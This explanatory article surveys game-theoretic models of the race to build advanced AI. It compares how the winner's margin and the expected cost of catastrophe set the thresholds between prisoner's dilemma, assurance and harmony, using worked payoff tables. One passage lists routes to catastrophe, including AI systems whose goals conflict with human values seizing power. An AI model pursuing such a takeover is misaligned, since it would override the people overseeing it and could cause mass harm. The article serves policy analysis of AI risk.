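# Whether the prize for winning the AI race or the cost of catastrophe grows faster as AI improves

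## The two stakes and the games they produce

Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each company, and each government with an interest in the outcome, has to decide how fast to go. It can race, which means developing at full speed with reduced care, or it can hold back. Holding back can mean pausing, which is stopping for a time, or pacing, which is advancing only as fast as safety work allows.

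The decision whether to race depends on two stakes, the prize for winning and the danger of catastrophe. A more capable system is a greater prize for whoever has it first, but it may also do more damage if its makers hurried, and damage on the largest scale would fall on everyone, including the winner. Rivals push each other to race if the prize outweighs the danger, but they have a reason to hold back together if it doesn't. Both stakes change as the systems improve, so which one is greater may also change.

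### What an actor can win and lose

Abraham and colleagues, writing for the policy research organisation RAND, say that coming first might bring a country influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. The largest prize in the literature is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects racing but sets out its advocates' reasoning. They argue that AGI would automate most or all labour, that economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority, and that a nation that came second would be at the winner's mercy. Their most common fear is that an authoritarian state would win.

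In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the country that comes second still gets a positive payoff because it adopts the technology that the first one built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets the value of a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 1 − W, where W runs from 0 (second place is as good as first) to 1 (the winner takes everything). Among companies, the gap between first and second place is commercial. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives every surviving lab a basic value and the winner an additional prize.

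This gap between first and second place is the winner's margin, and it can be small even if AI as a whole is worth trillions. If both sides will enjoy new medicines and faster science whoever invents them, those benefits give neither side a reason to beat the other. Each side may still want them sooner, which Gan counts separately as a gain from early arrival.

Racing also only improves an actor's chance of gaining the margin between first and second place. If a company or state values first place at 100 and second place at 40, its margin is 60. If racing raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, the gain from racing is 60 × 0.2, or 12.

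In a catastrophe both sides lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophe as an event or set of related events that kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm. They describe five routes to one. AI systems with goals at odds with human values might seize power. A group might use obedient AI to dominate the world. A state might start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Disruptions might accumulate until societies can no longer recover. People might gradually hand power to AI systems because competition rewards it. Teaching AI systems to act as their designers intend would, by itself, remove only the first of these.

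The loss that matters for a decision is the loss to the actor making it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose only loss from a catastrophe is the end of their own profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also took society's losses into account. The expected catastrophe cost is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the actor's loss, so the same catastrophe can have a different expected cost for a company, its government and the public.

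### One payoff table

Game theorists describe such a choice by listing what each player receives for every combination of moves. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) gives about the smallest possible example. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. Starting it corresponds to racing, and not starting it to holding back.

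A player that races gains 1 but causes expected damage r to each player. Conitzer considers two extremes, one where the dangers add up, so that two racers expose each player to 2r, and one where two racers are no more dangerous than one. The table lists one player's payoffs, and because the players are alike, it applies to the other too.

| Damage r | Do the dangers add up? | Both hold back | Only this player races | Only the rival races | Both race | Game |
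|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | yes | 0 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 | Deadlock |
| 3/4 | yes | 0 | 1/4 | −3/4 | −1/2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3/2 | yes | 0 | −1/2 | −3/2 | −2 | Harmony |
| 3/2 | no | 0 | −1/2 | −3/2 | −1/2 | Assurance game |

The way to read a row is to compare the player's two options for each move the rival could make. When r is 3/4 and the rival holds back, a player gets 1/4 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the rival races, the player gets −1/2 by racing and −3/4 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both race and get −1/2, though both would get 0 if they held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back is worth little in it because each side gains by breaking the promise even if the other keeps it.

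At r = 1/4, racing is again the better move whatever the rival does, but now two racers receive 1/2 each and both prefer this to mutual safety. Game theorists call this a deadlock. A single round of the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is also a deadlock, in which two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Players accumulate risk over the rounds, which turns the full game into a dilemma, and mutual safety earns them more overall once that risk can exceed about 13 percent.

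When r is 3/2 and the dangers are additive, a player loses more than it gains by racing, whether or not its rival races. In this game, called harmony, each side holds back out of self-interest, so no treaty is needed.

The last row is harder, because the right move depends on the rival's. If the rival holds back, a player should hold back too, since 0 beats −1/2. If the rival races, the player should race, since −1/2 beats −3/2. The game therefore has two equilibria, meaning sets of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In one, both players hold back, and in the other, both race. Both prefer the first. In writing about AI, this assurance game is also called a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

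Which of the two equilibria the players reach depends on what they expect each other to do. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, argued that states cooperate more readily when each expects the other to cooperate, when they gain little by exploiting others and lose little by being exploited, and when they gain much from mutual cooperation and lose much from mutual non-cooperation.

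In Conitzer's numbers, a player that races collects its 1 even if the other races too, as though there were enough reward for both. Abraham and colleagues instead assume that exactly one country comes first, and that two racing countries have the same even odds of winning as two that hold back. When both race, their efforts cancel out and only the danger remains, so deadlock cannot arise, and a small danger produces a prisoner's dilemma instead. One-shot models can be used to calculate the thresholds between games, which depend on such assumptions.

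### Total risk and added risk

The harmony and assurance rows start from the same damage, 3/2, and differ only when the rival is already racing. In harmony, a second racer adds another 3/2 of damage, which outweighs the gain of 1 from joining. In the assurance game, the first racer already brings the full danger, so joining adds no damage and still gains 1.

Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a duplex whose builder may have used extremely flammable materials. If the materials are that bad, a single lit candle burns down the whole house, so a tenant living there alone would never light one. But a tenant whose neighbour already lights candles is no safer for going without them.

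So an actor deciding whether to race compares its gain from racing with the cost of the risk its racing adds, not with the whole expected cost of catastrophe. Suppose the actor in the earlier example, whose gain from racing is 12, would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If both sides race, the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent, so the expected cost is 200, twice the value of first place. But if the probability would still be 19 percent with this actor holding back, its racing adds one percentage point, an expected cost of 10. That is less than its gain of 12, so it races.

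If the technology were much safer, there might be a 3 percent chance of catastrophe if this actor races and none otherwise. The expected cost would fall from 200 to 30, but racing would add all of it. Because 30 exceeds the gain of 12 from racing, the actor would hold back, even though it raced when the expected cost was 200.

How much one actor's racing adds to the danger depends on what causes the catastrophe, and the models differ on this. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a single racing country is enough to impose the whole shared cost, so a second one adds nothing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's conduct matters. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it held back. For two equal rivals, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that they chart, their formulas give a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if both race and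 about 12 percent if only one does, since the one racing will probably win. The first racer therefore adds about 12 percentage points and the second about 3.

In Gan's model, three labs that move at the same speed each produce a third of the industry's hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe may occur at a given moment if none has occurred yet. A lab that slows down alone can remove only its own third. It also counts only the harm to its own stake, though its speed endangers the others too. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

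A loss that both players share can have no effect on how much a player gains by deploying first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first player to deploy AGI gets most of its value if the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended, and bears a loss D if it is not. If the second player bears the same D with the same probability, D cancels out of the difference between their payoffs, however large it is.

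Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this objection to their own case against racing. If the opponent races anyway, most of the danger exists regardless, and joining in adds little. They take no position on what to do against an opponent that is certain to race, but they reply that no opponent is certain to, and that one's own choice affects the opponent's. An actor that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary. If they are right, racing adds more risk than a table of simultaneous moves suggests, because the rival's reaction adds risk too. How much risk racing adds therefore depends heavily on whether rivals respond to restraint.

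### Level, growth and belief

People who claim that the prize outweighs the danger, or the reverse, often mix up three questions: which stake is larger now, which grows faster as AI improves, and which the actors believe is larger.

The stake that is larger today may not be the one that grows faster. Suppose the gain from racing is 12 today and the cost of the added risk is 10, and each new generation of systems doubles the gain and triples the cost. The actor races today, but one generation later the gain is 24 and the cost is 30, so it has reason to stop. If the cost starts at 1 instead, it takes seven generations to overtake the gain. The growth rates alone therefore don't show whether the cost will overtake the gain soon or long after the race is over.

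In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both the prize and the danger can grow as AI improves. A firm's profit at any moment is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. A lead of a given size therefore brings in more money the further both firms have advanced. The hazard is zero while the leading firm's capability is at or below a moving safety threshold, and above the threshold it can rise with the distance between them. Capability that grows in step with safety therefore adds no danger. The two stakes are also linked, because a disaster ends all future profits, so a firm with more profit ahead of it has more to lose.

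Actors base their decisions on their own estimates of the stakes. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of uncontrolled AI as fixed in their mathematics, but they observe that states will act on the cost as they perceive it. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks and rewards. Without that assumption, a country that fears catastrophe more than defeat may still race because it thinks its rival fears defeat more than catastrophe.

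Different evidence bears on each question. Evidence on the level of the stakes includes economic estimates of what AI is worth and expert judgments of how probable a catastrophe is. Most of these are totals, which don't separate the value that goes only to the winner or the danger that any one actor adds. Estimating growth requires repeated measurements of revenue, capability and accidents, and models that track capability and hazard over time. Formal models show which quantities matter and what follows from given values, but they don't measure either stake. Surveys and public statements are evidence of what people believe. Experiments show how people choose when they know the payoffs, but the experimenter sets those payoffs, so the results aren't evidence of how large the real ones are.

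The actions of developers and governments are the most direct evidence of what they believe about the two stakes, but also the most ambiguous. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that races thinks the prize is larger than the danger, or thinks the danger is larger but expects its rivals to race whatever it does.

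## One-shot models of when the risk outweighs the wish to win

In the simplest formal models of an AI race, each rival chooses only once how careful to be. The modeller fixes the stakes beforehand, so one can calculate how large the danger must be, relative to the winner's margin, for a rival to do better by holding back. The numbers below illustrate the modellers' formulas and are not estimates of the real stakes.

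### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Later modellers often start from this paper. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

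A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's win as 40 percent as bad as disaster. Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, where the two are equally bad. They acknowledge that teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster, but they leave that case out of their model.

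Even with this cap, teams can still choose less than complete safety. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth e, but only if the AI turns out safe, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ. Lower safety hurts the team only if it wins, which has probability 1/n among n equal teams, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), and they choose complete safety if μ is at least en.

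With two teams and a μ of 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25 when enmity is 1, and the probability of disaster is 75 percent. The probability falls to 50 percent at an enmity of 0.5 and to zero at 0.25. Enmity is the winner's margin as a share of everything a disaster would destroy, so it falls if the margin shrinks or if disaster gets worse while the margin stays the same. In this model, the race therefore becomes safer if the cost of catastrophe grows faster than the prize.

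The race also becomes more dangerous if the teams learn everyone's capabilities. If everyone knows the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, so overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e. The leader takes precautions only up to that point. A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1 is only 30 percent safe. If the enmity is 0.3, the same lead allows complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows any capabilities and 67 percent if everybody knows all of them.

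Bova and colleagues use the model to study a pledge by firms to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. The losers also place some value on the donations, so the pledge shrinks the gap between winning and losing. If firms pledge half of the prize and consider the prize going to good causes 40 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 falls to 0.5. The pledge gives firms less reason to hurry, though it doesn't make the technology itself safer.

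### A threshold for two countries

Teams in Armstrong's model can choose how much to reduce their precautions, while Abraham and colleagues give two countries only two options, a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less weight on limiting risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to be first. If only one races, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country races, both bear an expected catastrophe cost c, measured in the same units as A and B.

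Suppose the rival holds back. A country that also holds back expects 0.5A + 0.5B, and one that races expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the former from the latter leaves

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

The first part of this expression is the gain from racing. Racing pays if that gain is larger than c.

If the rival races, holding back yields xA + (1 − x)B − c, and racing yields 0.5A + 0.5B − c. The cost c drops out because the country pays it either way, and racing is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive. So a country always races if its rival does, and c affects only whether it holds back when its rival holds back. If this gain from racing exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds the gain, it is an assurance game. For the game to become harmony, holding back would have to make a country more likely to come first, which Abraham and colleagues consider a reversal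 of the usual dynamic.

The table gives one country's payoffs for two sets of stakes. In both, x is 0.3, so racing alone adds 20 percentage points to the chance of coming first.

| | A = 100, B = 20, c = 20 | A = 260, B = 20, c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's margin | 80 | 240 |
| Gain from racing | 16 | 48 |
| Both hold back | 60 | 140 |
| Only this country races | 56 | 148 |
| Only the rival races | 24 | 52 |
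| Both race | 40 | 100 |
| Game | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |

The catastrophe cost doubles between the columns, but the margin triples, so the countries lose their reason to hold back. Evidence that AI has become more dangerous therefore doesn't by itself show that rivals have more reason for restraint. Their choice depends on c as a share of the margin, which falls from 25 percent to about 17 percent, below the threshold of 20 percent (0.5 − x). The threshold also changes with x. If x were 0.1 with the original stakes, racing alone would add 40 percentage points to the chance of winning, the gain would be 32, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma even though neither the prize nor the danger had changed.

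An assurance game doesn't guarantee restraint, because both countries racing is still an equilibrium. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it does better to hold back too when q × c is larger than the gain from racing. In the left-hand column, q has to exceed 16/20, or 80 percent. If c were 160, q would only have to exceed 10 percent. So a rising cost of catastrophe still matters once the game is an assurance game, because each country needs less confidence in the other's restraint. Abraham and colleagues don't calculate this, but they conclude that shared fear of catastrophe will produce cooperation only if the United States and China can verify each other's commitments.

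Much of this depends on the assumption that a second racing country adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among their model's limitations. Suppose instead that the second racer adds a cost, d. With a gain of 16 and c and d both at 20, each country holds back whatever the other does, so the game is harmony. If c is 10 and d is still 20, each country wants to race only if the other doesn't, so the game is chicken.

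They also treat c as independent of A and B, and leave any link between them to future work. This is a large omission for the question of which stake grows faster. If a more capable system brings both a greater prize and a greater danger, the two columns of the table are two points on a single curve relating prize to danger, which the model doesn't include.

### Four worlds and four thresholds

In a May 2026 preprint, Roussel and colleagues study the race to artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and allow one state to be ahead of the other. In their model, a winner that paused always has a safe system, while a winner that raced has one with probability 0.85 in the main case.

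On the scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, a catastrophe is worth −C, so a C of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. C stays the same if the prize and the harm from catastrophe both double, and rises if the harm grows faster than the prize. If the harm doubles while the prize triples, a C of 2 falls to about 1.3.

Each state faces two questions, whether to pause if the rival pauses and whether to pause even if the rival races. With two states, that makes four thresholds for C. Let L be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, s the safety of a racing state, and σ the degree of technological uncertainty. The boost from racing is b = (1 − s)/σ, and exp is the exponential function. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if C is at least

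W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−b)) × L − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if C is at least

sW/(1 − s) × (exp(b) − 1) × L − 1.

Two equal rivals have the same thresholds because L is one half for both. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), each threshold is how much racing raises a state's chance of a safe win, divided by how much it raises the chance of catastrophe. The table shows this calculation for σ = 0.1, first with the safety level of 0.85 and then with a more reckless 0.7. The last column is calculated from unrounded figures.

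| Safety of a racing state | The rival | Chance of a safe win if this state pauses | Chance of a safe win if it races | Catastrophe risk that its racing adds | Threshold for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | pauses | 50% | 69.5% | 12.3 points | 1.6 |
| 0.85 | races | 18.2% | 42.5% | 2.7 points | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | pauses | 50% | 66.7% | 28.6 points | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | races | 4.7% | 35.0% | 1.4 points | 21 |

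At a safety level of 0.85, both states race if C is below 1.6, although both would be better off pausing together. Roussel and colleagues call this prisoner's dilemma preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, which they call trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever its rival does, which they call safe harmony. A joint pause is therefore stable once a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as the prize is good, but a state would pause alone only if the catastrophe were almost nine times as bad.

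If racing is more reckless, the assurance region runs from 0.6 to 21. A state that breaks a joint pause now adds 28.6 points of catastrophe risk instead of 12.3, and its chance of a safe win improves by less, so even a modest C deters it. If its rival is already racing, however, a state that paused would leave the rival to win about 95 percent of the time, and most of the danger would remain. Joining the race adds only 1.4 points of risk. More dangerous racing therefore gives two states a stronger reason to keep a joint pause they trust, but a weaker reason to pause alone.

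The fourth world, subversion, requires a gap between the rivals. Suppose the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice (a lead of 0.1 in the model's units). At a safety level of 0.85, the leader will pause alongside its rival if C is above 0.4, but the laggard will do so only if C is above 2.8. At a C of 2, which would have allowed equal rivals to trust each other, the leader would accept a joint pause but the laggard would race regardless. The leader gains less from racing because it is likely to win anyway. A gap can also lower the C at which mutual restraint becomes the only equilibrium. Once C passes 4.3, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then pauses too because C is above its threshold of 2.8. Between equal rivals, C would have to reach 8.9.

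These thresholds change a lot with inputs that nobody has measured. If W is 0.5, the thresholds for equal rivals drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.3 and 3.9. If W is 1 but σ is 0.2, so that a speed advantage is less decisive, they are 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues therefore conclude that a smaller winner's advantage and some uncertainty about the technology both favour cooperation. They also suggest that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume, partly because they think governments increasingly fear losing control. The formulas support the direction of that claim, but how close states are depends on C, W, s and σ, whose values the model assumes.

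The result can be put in Armstrong's terms by rescaling the payoffs so that a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. Enmity then equals W/(1 + C). With W = 1, a C of 1.6 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.39, and a C of 8.9 to about 0.1. Both models therefore depend on how the winner's margin compares with the difference in payoff between a safe win and a catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues compare much the same two quantities, but their c already includes the probability of catastrophe.

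### Decisive contests and the number of rivals

That comparison determines less about the outcome if a small advantage decides who wins. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. If any player goes past a critical level of looseness, everyone suffers a catastrophe, but nobody knows what that level is. Looser technology is stronger, so it wins more often if no catastrophe happens. The risk depends only on the loosest player, so a more careful player can match the loosest one without adding risk, and does. In equilibrium all players choose the same level of looseness, which is determined by the player most eager to win.

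Polborn opens with the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War. When Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, heard that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean, he first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. In the model, such a person places no value on winning. Compton later decided to go ahead if the probability was below about three in a million, and the calculated probability was slightly lower.

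Suppose that a catastrophe is a loss of 1, winning is worth 0.1, and risk rises in proportion to looseness. The exponent α sets how much extra strength raises the chance of winning. With two players and a moderately decisive contest (α = 3), the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is about 7 percent. If α is 30, it is about 42 percent, and each player expects to lose 0.39, though each could have expected to gain 0.05 if both had stayed at a safe level. Polborn proves that if the contest is decisive enough, everyone chooses maximal recklessness, however small the prize.

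The size of the prize still matters. If winning were worth a hundredth of the cost of catastrophe, the probability at an α of 30 would fall from 42 percent back to about 7 percent. But if the contest became ten times as decisive over the same period, that would roughly undo the improvement. Anyone forecasting that the catastrophe will outgrow the prize therefore also needs to forecast how much a small lead will matter.

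The models disagree about whether more rivals raise the risk of catastrophe. With five players instead of two, the 42 percent in the example falls to 32 percent, and Polborn finds that two rivals are generally the worst case if the prize is no larger than the loss from catastrophe. In Armstrong's model, when teams have no information and enmity and μ are both 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. The results differ because only the winner can cause the catastrophe in Armstrong's model, so a team's own recklessness harms it only if it wins, which it usually doesn't among five teams. Any of Polborn's players can cause the catastrophe without winning, so each faces the whole danger of its own recklessness, and with more rivals a small increase in recklessness is less likely to win it the race.

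Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, favor having fewer firms in the race. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. They also find a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from AGI and above which firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

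A simple example shows how that can be rational. Suppose the prize is 100, a catastrophe costs each firm 100, and its probability is 20 percent however many firms compete. With two equal firms, each expects 0.8 × 50 − 20 = 20. With four, each expects 0, and with five, each expects −4. But a firm that left the five-way race would expect −20, because it would still face the 20 percent risk from the other four and have no chance of winning the prize. Dziuda gave this explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work.

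In that example, no single firm adds risk by racing, so none of them stops. But the firms would like everyone to slow down, and Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may be why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, more resources can make AI safer because developers spend some of them on safety.

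### Sabotage as a third choice

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as rivals that can also sabotage each other. In the one-shot game, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium both countries choose sabotage. A country that fears coming second can therefore sabotage its rival instead of accelerating, and it can be sabotaged even by a rival that holds back its own AI development.

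Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might bring, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. Conditions for cooperation may appear when he adds cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. In Abraham's model, too, a larger shared danger makes mutual restraint stable. With sabotage possible, however, an agreement to develop slowly would leave each side exposed unless it also covered attacks on the other's programme.

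### Snapshots without a path

A one-shot model can be solved again with different stakes, as in the two columns for x = 0.3, but it doesn't show how long the margin takes to rise from 80 to 240 and the catastrophe cost from 20 to 40, or whether someone reaches AGI in the meantime. The order of these increases also matters. If the cost reaches 40 while the margin is still 80, the countries have a period in which they need only 40 percent confidence in each other to hold back, and they might use it to set up inspections. If the margin reaches 240 while the cost is still 20, they are in a prisoner's dilemma almost from the start, and one of them may win before the cost catches up.

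Players in a one-shot game also cannot look ahead. A country that expected the prize to triple might race now to be in front by then, even if today's stakes alone would make it hold back. Another might pause now because it expected safety research to make a later race less dangerous. Roussel and colleagues expect that, in a game with successive moves, pausing would be rational until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of the opponent. Abraham and colleagues add a repeated version of their own game, in which AI brings returns before AGI arrives, but the stakes and the chance of AGI in each round stay constant. Finding out whether the cost catches up with the gain before the race ends requires a model in which capability, profit and hazard change as the rivals move.

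## Models in which capability, profit and danger grow over time

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets both stakes change while the firms are still choosing. At every moment, each of two firms picks a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the capability frontier is the capability of the leading firm. There is no hazard below a safety threshold, which rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. A racing firm therefore moves faster than the threshold, while a firm that paces moves at speed g. The hazard may jump when the frontier passes the threshold and may keep rising with the distance between them, but each further step must add no more hazard than the one before.

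A firm's own development raises its profit at a rate α and its rival's development lowers that profit at a rate β, so each firm's profit grows at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace.

### A hazard compared with a growth rate

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant, h. If both firms pace instead of racing, they give up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and avoid the hazard, so both gain if h is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that paces while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival doesn't slow down in return. But it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead, since only the frontier creates danger. It therefore prefers to pace if h is greater than (1 − g)α.

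Those two quantities are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem, which covers equilibria that hold from every starting position, with firms responding only to the current capabilities and threshold. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has two equally capable firms pacing along the threshold forever. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing isn't.

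In the table, β is 1, g is 0.5 and firms discount future profits at a rate of 5. The payoffs are the present value of expected profits for a firm that currently earns 100 per unit of time. The column for a leader that paces alone assumes that its lead lasts.

| α | Hazard | Cutoffs | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 and 1 | 22.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | Racing and pacing |
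| 4 | 0.9 | 1.5 and 2 | 28.6 | 34.5 | 25.0 | Racing only |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 and 1 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 20.0 | Pacing only |

If one unit of time is ten years, a hazard of 0.9 is about 9 percent a year, and a firm's own work raises its profit by about 20 percent a year when α is 2 and 40 percent when α is 4. The first two rows have the same danger, but pacing is no longer an equilibrium in the second because profit responds twice as strongly to capability, so a firm that holds back gives up more profit.

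The result depends on how quickly the prize grows compared with the probability of losing it, not on the amount of profit. A firm that earned ten times as much would make the same choices, because it would gain ten times as much from racing and lose ten times as much in a disaster.

The middle region resembles the assurance game, but the firms don't have to move at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate it with a leader that is on the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 per unit of current profit. Pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then races and, by their formula, 0.370 if the rival then paces. The leader's best move therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after it catches up.

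In this illustration the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises by 6.4 for each unit of distance from it. Because the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh apply the same cutoffs to an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. This is an average of the hazards the firms would face during a race, with less weight on later ones because the firms discount later profits and may not survive to earn them. The effective hazard here is 0.9, although the actual hazard would exceed that level less than 0.3 units of time into a race.

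The theorem also requires the discount rate to exceed α − β. Otherwise, two firms that raced forever without a disaster would have infinitely valuable profits. On the ten-year scale, firms have to discount at more than 10 percent a year in the first row and more than 30 percent in the second.

A stronger condition applies if firms can react to everything that has happened so far. Racing is then the only possible outcome for two level firms on the threshold if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the discount rate plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the second row, this requires a discount rate of about 48 percent a year. More patient firms still couldn't pace forever, because either could do better by racing, but the proof no longer rules out more complicated arrangements. Between the cutoffs, such arrangements can be more profitable than pacing. If the discount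 rate plus the hazard is below α, firms can gain by taking turns at risky development, so their most profitable agreement isn't necessarily safe.

### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Raising g makes racing more attractive, because the frontier pulls away from the threshold more slowly and a race is less dangerous. It also means that pacing gives up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first, so faster safety research never makes pacing harder to sustain in their model. In the second row of the table, pacing becomes possible once g reaches 0.7, and racing is no longer an equilibrium above 0.775.

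Safety research can't always rule out racing, however. If the hazard rises from zero in proportion to the frontier's distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even as g approaches 1, because the frontier then stays so close to the threshold that the race is barely dangerous. With α at 2, β at 1 and a discount rate of 3, the model's formulas imply that racing remains an equilibrium whenever the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance.

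Patience makes pacing more attractive only if the hazard rises during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers that come later. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate cancels out of both cutoffs.

### The point of no return

Capability above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner call this state risk, as opposed to the risk of making the next advance. Two firms that have overshot the threshold therefore have to wait for safety research to catch up, giving up growth while the danger continues.

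A longer wait is worth less. Fudenberg and Koh prove that there is a single distance above the threshold beyond which even level firms prefer to keep racing forever. By their formulas, this distance is 0.036 units in the first row of the table. Two racing firms cover it in 0.07 units of time, or between eight and nine months if a unit is ten years. In the third row, where pacing is the only one of the two equilibria that exists, the distance is still only about 0.054. So even in a "pacing only" case, firms that start too far above the threshold will race until disaster under the same strategies.

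A large lead can also prevent pacing. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, so a leader that waits on the threshold loses its lead. In the first row, a leader would accept this only if it were less than about 0.17 units ahead, or roughly 20 months of racing on the ten-year scale. With a larger lead, it would race forever. In the third row, a leader on the threshold paces however large its lead is, because it does better by pacing than by racing, even if its rival never slows down.

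### Models that rivals can't see

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that keep new models internal for a fixed time, L, before deploying them. Until then, the rival can't see the models, which create neither profit nor danger. Each firm paces until it sees a departure from pacing, and then it races. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival then races too but never closes the gap.

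Pacing therefore survives only if L is short enough. With the first row's values, their formula gives about 0.35 units as the longest lag that allows pacing, or three and a half years on the ten-year scale. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the longest lag would be about six months. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below 0.5, and can hold at any lag if it is 1 or above. Racing by both firms is also an equilibrium at every lag, so fast disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

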